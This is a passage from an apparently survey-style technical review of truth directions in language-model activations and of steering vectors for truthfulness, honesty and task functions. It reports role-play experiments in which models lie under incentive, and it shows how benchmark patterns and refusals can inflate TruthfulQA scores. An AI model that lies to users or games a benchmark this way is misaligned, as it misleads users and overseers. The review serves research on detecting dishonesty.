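The last row is a problem, however, because the direction for likely text, which is a poor guide to truth, raised false translations by 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, nearly as much as the direction from city locations did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is probably because the test statements were all affirmative translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95. The test could therefore hardly distinguish making the model treat a translation as true from making it treat the translation as expected. Negated translations would have been a better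 test, because their truth and probability diverge. The experiment also measured only the label that the model gave, not whether the model would go on to use a false translation, for instance when translating a sentence that contained the word.

### A second direction for negated statements

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements generalise better, but it wasn't clear why. There could be one truth direction, or one for each type of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, propose that an activation is approximately

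a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic and type of sentence, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both types of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

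Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). After the topic averages are subtracted, the four kinds of statement have the positions in the table. For affirmative statements alone, the difference in means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). For both types together, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 2) | Score along (2, 0) |
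|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Poland (false) | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Poland (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

A vector learned from affirmative statements gives every negated statement a score of 0, so it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore compatible with a general truth direction. Their classifier's training data was not enough to separate that direction from the other one.

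The second coordinate, along t_P, is positive exactly when the statement would be true without the "not". It is therefore hard to distinguish from what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as the link between "Paris" and "France", which is present whether or not the sentence is negated. If t_P tracks this association, only t_G should be called a truth direction, and t_P is a by-product of how the model recalls facts.

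The formula also explains why the angle between the true-false differences for affirmative and negated statements can change across layers. The difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so their dot product is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). The two differences point in roughly opposite directions if t_P is longer, are perpendicular if the lengths are equal, and roughly align if t_G is longer. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark had found them opposite in early layers, about perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned later. If the formula holds there, whether a vector from affirmative statements works on negated ones will depend on the layer.

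Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by least squares, mainly from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. Along t_G, a true statement ranked above a false one 98% of the time. On topics left out of training, their classifier was right 93.9% of the time. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, losing only a few percentage points. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

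They also tested their classifier on lies. The model played roles in 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, an estate agent tells a buyer that he knows of no problem with bugs, and depending on the version, the house either has termites or doesn't. The classifier sorted 104 clear-cut replies into lies and truthful answers with 93.8% accuracy. Since much the same reply can be true in one version and false in the other, the activations must reflect more than its wording. But the true replies were also the honest ones, so this test can't show whether the classifier detects truth or honesty.

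To test whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues removed the topic averages, then averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each dataset. Two principal components explained over 60% of the remaining variation, and adding statements with "and" or "or" and statements in German did not produce a significant third component. The same two components explained only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. After the plane of t_G and t_P was removed, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it used features that did not carry over to other topics. Some transfer to other topics returned when they also trained on statements with "and", so there is probably at least one weaker shared direction. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

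Under this formula, steering a false statement to a true one requires adding (2, 2) if the statement is affirmative and (2, −2) if it is negated. Adding (2, 0) corrects the first coordinate in both cases but leaves the second unchanged. Whether that is enough depends on which coordinate the later layers use, and Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work. Marks and Tegmark's table gives slight evidence that the general direction matters more. The difference in means from cities worked better when the data included negated statements, even though every statement in the steering test was affirmative.

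### Rewording, translation and other tasks

Haller and colleagues asked whether true and false statements can still be separated at all when the wording is unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were to a model by their perplexity, which is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of one in 20. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

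Unlike in earlier work, they trained a new probe for each version of the data. This matters because a probe trained on clean text may fail on text with typos just because truth lies along a different direction there. If a probe trained on the text with typos also fails, the activations no longer separate true from false in a way that such a probe can find.

In most cases, performance got worse as perplexity rose, whether the test used a linear probe, a non-linear probe, or the model's own stated probability that a statement was true. The decline was steepest for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and it was no smaller for questions the model normally answered correctly. Measured with the non-linear probe, Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model and Gemma 3 4B the most. When asked directly, however, larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

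Negation did not hurt the performance of the non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe rather than the model's representation. The two-direction formula also predicts that negation would do no harm, because true and false negated statements are as far apart as true and false affirmative ones.

Their title calls the models' knowledge "brittle", which somewhat overstates the evidence. If typos garble the name of a city, a model may fail to recognise the city, as a person might, and then its activations have no truth value to represent. The researchers admit that some of their changes are unnatural and that rarer but normal phrasings would be a fairer test. They also read activations at the last token, but Marks and Tegmark found that the largest Llama 2 model gathers information at the end of a statement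 only in some contexts. If Llama 3.1 70B is similar, its poor result may be partly due to the probe's position.

Translation is the most puzzling case. It did more damage than expected from its low perplexity, whereas Bürger and colleagues reported only a small loss when they tested a probe trained on English on German. One of them, a German speaker, had checked every translation, while Haller and colleagues relied on a translation system for French and Spanish. Translation mistakes may explain some of the gap, but it isn't clear that they explain all of it.

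The evidence on transfer between tasks is more negative. Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which truth probes failed to transfer between datasets and tasks, including *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian and others, 2025). They also cite work that found transfer between tasks that call for similar skills. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether every model has a consistent truth direction.

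Some newer models at least have matching directions. Sadeghi and Becker, whose three models included Qwen3.5-9B, fitted a linear map between each pair of models' activations on neutral text and used it to transfer probes between them. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, though most of these comparisons were inconclusive by the study's own criteria. All the truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, so the result shows agreement between models on one benchmark but not across tasks.

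### One direction, a plane or many features

The strongest version of the single-direction view would be a universal truthfulness hyperplane, the idea in the title of *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). A linear probe with direction v and offset b draws its boundary at the hyperplane v·h + b = 0, a flat surface perpendicular to v. A universal hyperplane would need the same v and b for every kind of statement. Bürger and colleagues' data are evidence against a shared b, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different offsets even along t_G. This doesn't affect steering, which replaces h with h + αv and doesn't use b.

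There is some reason to expect a shared direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. A signal that applies to any topic is useful to such a model because the truth of one statement is a clue to the truth of the next. But the signal only has to track whether the surrounding text is reliable, so the model has no obvious reason to use the same direction to judge the answer to an exam question.

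For short factual statements, the evidence favours a small subspace that contains one general direction. A probe trained on numbers works on Spanish vocabulary, and one trained on plain statements works on an estate agent's reply about termites, which unrelated topic features would not explain. The case for a general direction across different tasks is weak. The leftover signal for cities shows that task-bound features exist, and a probe trained on a single task will mix them with whatever is general. The probe's failure on other tasks therefore doesn't prove that the tasks share nothing, just as the failure on statements with "not" didn't prove that there was no general truth direction.

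It also remains possible, as Herrmann and Levinstein worry, that probes detect whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements can't settle this. Probes trained on TruthfulQA do separate its true answers from its false ones, many of which are popular misconceptions, but they could be relying on the answers' writing style. It would be more convincing if a direction learned from statements about cities and numbers ranked the true answers above the misconceptions.

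## Steering a model towards truthful answers

If a direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, adding that direction while the model answers a question might make it answer truthfully. Most researchers who have tried this tested it on TruthfulQA, so the strength of their evidence depends on how that benchmark scores answers.

### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model gives false answers. The model may have learned too little, as when GPT-3 answered that 1241 × 123 is 14812 (it is 152,643), or it may have learned well from text that repeats people's mistakes. The paper calls answers of the second kind imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions in 38 categories, written to provoke them. Lin, Hilton and Evans included 437 of these questions only after checking that GPT-3 did not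 consistently answer them correctly.

In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and a judge decides whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer to every question. It is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. A human participant gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both. Changing the prompt greatly affected the share of truthful answers but hardly affected the share that were both. So even before anyone tried steering, a model could be made to look more truthful by making it say less.

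Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers to judge truthfulness. This automatic judge agreed with their own judgments 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training. A similar model judged informativeness. Later researchers mostly use automatic judges and report the share of answers judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative.

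The multiple-choice version needs no judge. In its most common form, the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, and the model scores a point if the true answer is the most probable. Refusing to answer scores no points unless a refusal is among the options, so the two versions can give different results for the same steering vector.

### Inference-time intervention

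The best-known attempt is that of Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method works on the outputs of single attention heads, before these enter the residual stream:

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with each of its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run every pair through the model and record the output of every head at the last token.
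2. Train a separate linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest. In LLaMA-7B, many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.
4. For each of these heads, take the difference in means between true and false pairs, scale it to length 1 and call it θ. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
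5. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every new token.

Multiplying by σ adjusts the shift to each head's normal range. With α = 15, a head whose outputs typically vary by 0.2 along its direction receives a shift of 3, and one whose outputs vary by 0.02 receives a shift of 0.3. Each head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix Q, so the whole intervention in a layer amounts to adding

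α(Q₁σ₁θ₁ + Q₂σ₂θ₂ + …)

with one term for each selected head. This sum is the same for every question. The method is therefore a set of ordinary steering vectors, one for each layer that contains selected heads.

The table gives the results without and with the intervention, in per cent. Dividing the product by the truthful rate gives the informative rate.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
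|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions. The abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as an increase in truthfulness, but each figure is the product of the two rates.

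A separate comparison on LLaMA-7B used the best strength for each type of direction. A random direction raised the product only from 30.5% to 31.2%, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the gain. The probe's own direction reached 34.8% and the difference in means 42.3%, which is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for prediction is not the best one for steering. The choice of heads also mattered, since the product reached only 35.4% when Li and colleagues shifted every head instead of a selected few.

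"Inference-Time Intervention" interprets its probe results as evidence that the model has information about the truth that it doesn't put into its answers. In LLaMA-7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the generated answers. However, the probes learned from people's labels to sort existing answers into true and false, whereas the model had to produce its own answers without any training on the benchmark. The gap could be partly due to what the probes learned about the benchmark's style.

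The multiple-choice results are another reason for caution. The vector doubled Alpaca's truthful answers but raised its multiple-choice accuracy by only 4 points. It clearly changed what Alpaca wrote, but for most questions it did not change which reference answer Alpaca gave the highest probability. Both results are possible because the true reference answer can become more probable without overtaking all the false ones. Still, the gap suggests that the vector partly changed the kind of answer Alpaca gives, most likely by making it refuse more often.

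### How much of the gain is refusal

As α increased, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often. Li and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and chose α partly using the product, which is supposed to penalise empty answers.

Multiplying truthfulness by informativeness penalizes refusals only weakly. Suppose a model gives informative answers to 100 questions, 40 of them correct. Its score is 40% × 100% = 40%. If a vector makes it say "no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, to 20 of the questions it was getting wrong, it becomes truthful on 60% and informative on 80%. Its score rises to 48%, although it answers no more questions correctly. Even if it refuses 20 questions at random, losing 8 correct answers, its score rises slightly, to 52% × 80% = 41.6%.

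A better measure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If T is the truthful rate, I is the informative rate, and every uninformative answer counts as truthful, this share is

T + I − 1

which is smaller than the product by (1 − T)(1 − I). In the example, it stays at 40% when the model refuses the questions it was getting wrong, and falls to 32% when it refuses at random.

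By this measure, Alpaca improved from about 32% to 64%, Vicuna from 48% to 72% and LLaMA-7B from 28% to 38%. Refusal therefore explains almost none of Alpaca's gain in truthful answers, over a quarter of Vicuna's and nearly half of LLaMA-7B's. These are estimates, because a judge may mark some uninformative answers as false, but the objection clearly applies to only some of the models.

Newer methods can also avoid most of the loss of informativeness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to compute the interventions. On Llama-3-8B, its method raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by about 17%. Over 96% of the answers remained informative, so few of them could have been refusals. Competing methods in the same comparison made answers less informative.

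A milder form of the objection still applies, because an informative answer can claim very little. For example, "There is no scientific evidence that this works" is a relevant and usually safe reply to a question about a folk remedy. If a vector made the model more likely to write such sentences, they would pass both judges.

### Patterns in the answers

A model can also score well by exploiting how people wrote the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. A model can often find the correct answer by picking the one least like the others. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct,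 so both must be wrong.

Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom created the benchmark, replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar length and format. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have done worse without them. Nearly all did better, and scores on the two versions correlated strongly. Evans and colleagues conclude that earlier results are probably valid. They also point out that the trick works best when the model sees all the options at once, as has become common. In the original procedure, which Li and colleagues followed, the model scores each answer separately.

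This is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of ordinary models, but it doesn't fully cover steering vectors. A vector computed from TruthfulQA's own answers can include any pattern that distinguishes the true ones. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the dataset, reports that true answers are slightly longer and more hedged, and that 25% of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A difference in means computed from these answers will therefore probably have a component for contradicting the question, which would also help on new questions from the benchmark. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that scores would otherwise overstate how truthful a model is.

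Li and colleagues also tested their vector on other datasets, applying it with no further tuning to three sets of questions in multiple-choice form. LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam questions). Merely promoting "no" would not help much with naming a person or a date, so something more general did transfer, though the gains are far smaller than on TruthfulQA.

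### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Other vectors have raised multiple-choice scores more than inference-time intervention did. Zou and colleagues reported an improvement of 18.1 percentage points over the unsteered model on TruthfulQA, without using any labels. They found a direction for honesty by giving a chat model the same instruction and output under two prompts, only one of which called for honesty, and comparing the activations. This avoids learning the style of TruthfulQA's answers. But not all of their control methods add one fixed vector, so the improvement may not have come from one.

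A vector is useful in practice only if it beats simpler methods that use the same data. Li and colleagues made this comparison using 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, scoring each method by the product of its truthfulness and informativeness rates. On LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning scored 36.1%, their vectors 43.5%, and a prompt containing example questions and answers 49.5%. The prompt did not make the answers less informative. Adding the vectors to the prompt raised the score to 51.4%, so the gains from the two methods overlapped a great deal.

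At Google DeepMind, Turner and Kurzeja used gradient descent to train a steering vector that made correct TruthfulQA answers more probable than incorrect ones. The vector raised scores by more than 10% in the first version of Gemini 1.5 and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Training a vector also seemed much more effective than contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Turner and Kurzeja reported that contrastive activation addition had improved multiple-choice accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 3 points, compared with about 15 for a trained vector.

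The advantage over prompting disappeared when Google updated Gemini 1.5. A vector still raised multiple-choice accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but a prompt with 256 examples reached 95%. The vector had previously improved the answers that the model wrote freely, but now it made them slightly worse. Turner and Kurzeja confirmed this by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was which. These results are what one would expect if the vector had learned the patterns of the test rather than truthfulness, and Turner and Kurzeja consider this possible.

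*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of steering vector with a plain instruction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.66 on TruthfulQA with neither, between 0.61 and 0.69 with the vectors, and 0.73 with the instruction. The margins of error are about 0.09, so the ranking is uncertain, but these results show no sign of the large gains reported in 2023.

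One likely reason is that newer models already do better before steering. Evans and colleagues say a TruthfulQA score depends on background knowledge and on a "truthful orientation", which companies now strengthen when they train a model to follow instructions. A vector that supplies this orientation adds less if training or a sentence in the prompt already supplies most of it.

### Steering through a random projection

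The results may also be modest because the difference in means doesn't capture everything that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose true statements lie at −1 and 1 along some direction, and false ones at −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the difference in means along that direction is 0, even though the false statements are more spread out.

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, try to recover such differences. They multiply the activation h by a random matrix A, which turns it into a longer list of 8,192 or 16,384 numbers. They then apply a function f that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.7. In the example, true statements now lie at −0.7 and 1, with an average of 0.15, and false ones at −2.1 and 3, with an average of 0.45. The averages differ, so there is a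 difference in means to add. Calling this difference d, the steered activation is

A⁺f⁻¹(f(Ah) + αd)

where f⁻¹ undoes the function and A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, undoes the projection. The vector d is fixed, but its effect on the original activation is not, because f⁻¹ enlarges changes to negative numbers. The method is therefore slightly more flexible than adding one vector to the residual stream.

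The gains on TruthfulQA were small. In Gemma-2-2B the product rose from 38.5% to 42.7%, compared with at most 40.6% for Mean-AcT, an existing method based on the difference in means. In Llama-3-8B it rose from 34.9% to 39.1%, compared with 37.1% for Mean-AcT. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

The two models also improved in opposite ways. Gemma's truthful rate fell from 70% to 67.5%, so its higher product must come from its informative rate, which rose from 55% to about 63%. Llama's truthful rate rose from 45% to 57.5%, but its informative rate fell from 77.5% to about 68%. We can hardly call the method a way to make models more truthful when it lowered Gemma's truthful rate.

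Pham and colleagues used only 81 questions. Half went to finding the vector, which left about 40 for the test. By the formula T + I − 1, the number of truthful and informative answers rose from 10 to about 12 in Gemma and from 9 to about 10 in Llama. They also reported the best of eleven steering strengths for each method, which favours lucky results, and did not compare steering with prompting. The experiment gives some support to the idea that the plain difference in means misses useful information, but almost none to the claim that recovering that information makes answers true.

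### Using knowledge and supplying it

A vector can only improve an answer if the model has what it needs to produce a better one. Consider two questions:

- What did scholars in the Middle Ages think was the shape of the Earth?
- Who won last Saturday's chess tournament in a certain small village?

A model has probably read both the popular story that people once thought the Earth was flat and the historians' correction that they thought it was round. If it is asked what they believed, a shift in its activations could favour the correction. Li and colleagues show LLaMA changing its answer on a question of this kind. If a model is asked who won a contest and its training data doesn't contain the winner's name, a vector could make it admit that it doesn't know, but couldn't supply the name.

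This limit exists because the researcher fixes the vector before the question arrives and adds the same numbers whatever the question is. There is no particular reason for a vector averaged over hundreds of unrelated questions to contain the answer to a new one, so anything specific to that question must come from the prompt or the weights. A researcher could get around the limit by training a vector to make the model write the winner's name, much as Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences, but that vector would be for one answer, which the researcher would have to know first.

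The results on TriviaQA fit this account. Guardieiro and colleagues derived vectors from the difference between questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly and those it did not. Without steering, the model produced the correct answer 52% of the time. It did worse with each of the five vectors, scoring at most 51% and as little as 38%. Instructing the model to answer factually made no difference. Li and colleagues found a small gain on TriviaQA, but in their test LLaMA only had to rank the correct answer above a plausible false one. This is easier, because a model may recognise a name that it can't recall.

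Honesty should be a more suitable target for steering than factual accuracy, since an honest model only has to report what it treats as true. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested steering for honesty on MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. They steered across the layers, with a strength that followed a bell curve peaking at one depth. This made six of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models more honest than they were with no steering or with steering at a single layer. In two of the models, the bell curve also worked better than other ways of distributing the same total strength.

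An honesty vector can be useful even if the steered answers aren't reliable enough to give to users. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* describes using one to generate a more honest version of a model's response. A second model then compares the two versions to help it spot flattery or manipulation in the original. The comparison can reveal a problem even if the steered version contains errors.

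### Telling truthfulness from caution

To find out whether a vector makes a model more truthful or only more cautious, researchers need to compare its answers to each question with and without the vector, instead of comparing overall rates. The model has become more truthful if false answers become correct, and more cautious if they become non-committal. This caution is useful because the model declines to answer where it would have been wrong, but it is indiscriminate if correct answers become non-committal at the same rate. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" vector is a fairly clear case of caution, since it produced many more "I don't know" answers and corrected few errors.

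Ordinary trivia questions are a good control for testing whether a steering vector captures truthfulness or just caution. Lin and colleagues created trivia questions by changing one to three words in TruthfulQA questions while keeping their form, and the largest models they tested answered them well. A truthfulness vector should leave those answers unchanged, while a caution vector should make the model refuse these questions too. At the same refusal rate, the truthfulness vector should also produce more correct answers than a vector made by contrasting "I don't know" with confident replies.

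None of this would detect a vector that makes the model contradict popular claims. That requires questions where the surprising answer is true, such as whether bananas are slightly radioactive. They are, because they contain potassium, so a truthfulness vector should make "yes" more likely and a scepticism vector should make it less likely. TruthfulQA has too few true answers of this kind to separate the two vectors well, given how much more often its true answers begin with a negation.

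## Vectors that make a model carry out a function

A steered model can score well on a TruthfulQA question just by answering cautiously. Such a shortcut is less likely to work for functions such as "give the antonym", because each input has its own correct output. A vector that promoted the same few words every time could not make a model write "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big".

### Learning a task from examples

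If the prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", even though the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the prompt is only "clean →", nothing in it indicates that the answer should be "dirty" rather than a synonym, a translation or the same word again.

In 2023, two groups independently looked for a vector that represents the task. The model would compute this vector from the examples and then apply it to the new word. Both groups found vectors that work this way on simple tasks.

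### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two steps. The model first turns the examples S into a vector θ, and then applies θ to the query x, so that its output is f(x; θ). If this is right, θ shouldn't depend on the query, and the second step shouldn't need the examples. An ordinary run can't test this, because every layer can draw on both. They separated the steps as follows:

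1. Give the model some examples and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Record the activation at the last arrow after a chosen layer L. This is the task vector θ.
2. Run the model again on the real query alone, "Corn →".
3. After layer L, replace the activation at the arrow with θ, and let the remaining layers finish. If θ represents "name the colour", the model should write "Yellow".

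The dummy query ensures that θ can't contain the answer for corn. A task vector is not quite a steering vector in the sense used so far, because θ replaces an activation instead of being added to one.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With only the query and no θ, their accuracy was 10–20%. In another experiment, the prompt contained examples of one task, but the inserted vector was for a different task. When the examples showed picking the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, it wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers seem to rely mainly on θ, even when the examples are for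 a different task.

All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and the experiments don't explain how the model computes θ or uses it.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues first averaged whole activations over many prompts. When they added the average for antonyms at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym of a new word 24.3% of the time without any examples. They suspected that only part of the average was responsible for this effect. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), the main difference between task vectors and function vectors is that a task vector is a whole activation from the residual stream, while a function vector comes from a small set of attention heads.

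Only attention heads move information between positions, so whatever the last position contains about the examples must have come through a head. Todd and colleagues picked out the important ones in five steps:

1. For each head a and task t, average the head's output at the last token over n prompts that demonstrate the task. They used 100 prompts with ten examples each. The average is

   ā_t = (1/n) Σᵢ a(pᵢ)

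2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the outputs among the inputs, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". These still show the format and the kind of word to write, but no longer show the rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of one head with ā_t, and measure how much the probability of the right answer y changes:

   effect = P(y | p̃, with a replaced by ā_t) − P(y | p̃)

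4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up the average outputs of the chosen heads A. The sum is the function vector for task t:

   v_t = Σ ā_t, over all heads a in A

For example, if replacing one head's output raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.14, the effect is 0.04. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of only about 0.05, so no single head is responsible for most of the model's performance. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2. A model's chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. When a prompt contains examples, these heads attend mostly to the examples' outputs, such as "cold" and "small".

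Todd and colleagues added the vector v_t to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The formula subtracts nothing, so v_t will include any response of the chosen heads to the format of the examples.

### How much of the task the vector restores

The table shows the average percentage accuracy on six tasks before and after adding the function vector. The tasks are giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English words into French, and forming past tenses and plurals.

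| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 → 90.8 | 5.5 → 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 → 90.7 | 6.7 → 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 → 96.5 | 8.2 → 83.8 |

Selecting attention heads made a large difference. Using the average of whole activations instead raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5%. On 34 further tasks, also without examples in the prompt, the function vectors gave an accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

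These figures count only the words that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of the benefit of examples the vector provides. Counting all words made little difference. Some vectors did much worse than the averages. GPT-J's vector for the past tense reached only about 20%, and its vectors for synonyms and sentiment had hardly any effect.

Todd and colleagues don't compare these results with random vectors. That would normally be a serious gap, but it matters less here because a random vector has almost no chance of making a model name the right capital for each country. Function vectors therefore satisfy the first premise for most of the tasks tested, because they change behaviour in line with the concept on inputs that weren't used to make them.

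### New templates and ordinary sentences

The prompts that produced the vectors all had the same layout, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. Todd and colleagues also tried the vectors on GPT-J with 20 other layouts, such as "input:" and "output:", or an arrow. In prompts without examples, the vectors raised accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. This gain of about 34 percentage points is around two-thirds of the 52-point gain in the original layout. With shuffled examples, the gain was about 85% of that in the original layout. Results varied a lot between layouts.

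The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues added the vector at the end of the prompt and at each new token, and counted a success if the right word appeared within the first few tokens. After 'The word "x", means', with different words in place of x, GPT-J wrote the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the vector, it completed a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary with "divorce". Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", it wrote the antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector.

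The vector for capital cities changed what GPT-J wrote about. After "A couple years ago I visited Mongolia, and I was", the model normally continues with how different the country was from the rest of the world. With the vector, it wrote that the narrator was in Ulaanbaatar. This is hard to explain as copying the format of the extraction prompts, because they contained only pairs of names.

But the vectors worked less well in some sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", those for French translation and the past tense succeeded only 19% and 16% of the time. The French vector also sometimes made GPT-J continue the sentence in French after translating the word. The prompts had involved only translating single words, so besides carrying out the function, the vector probably makes the model more likely to write in French generally.

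### Why promoted words don't explain the effect

When Todd and colleagues decoded the vectors into vocabulary, many of the top words were possible outputs of the task. The capitals vector decoded to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector decoded to words like "received" and "changed". The antonym vector instead decoded to words about reversal, such as "negate", and the French vector decoded to nonsense.

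Todd and colleagues tested whether these words were enough by using gradient descent to make new vectors that decode to the same words with the same probabilities. One version matched only the top 100 words, and the other matched all 50,000 or so. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy (%) without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Same top 100 words | Same full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
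| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Matching the top 100 words barely worked for antonyms, capitalisation and French, but for capital cities, promoting their names recovered most of the effect. The high scores in the last column are not good evidence that vocabulary explains the other tasks. A GPT-J activation has only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matched 50,000 word scores exactly would have to be nearly identical to the original.

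A more direct test is to see which words the vector makes more probable for a particular input. A vector that only promoted words directly would favour the same words whatever the input. For Syria, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9, making it over a hundred times more probable, but raised that of "London" by only 2.2. For South Africa, the first part of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7 and "London" by 1.3. So even for capitals, the vector has a large effect that depends on the country.

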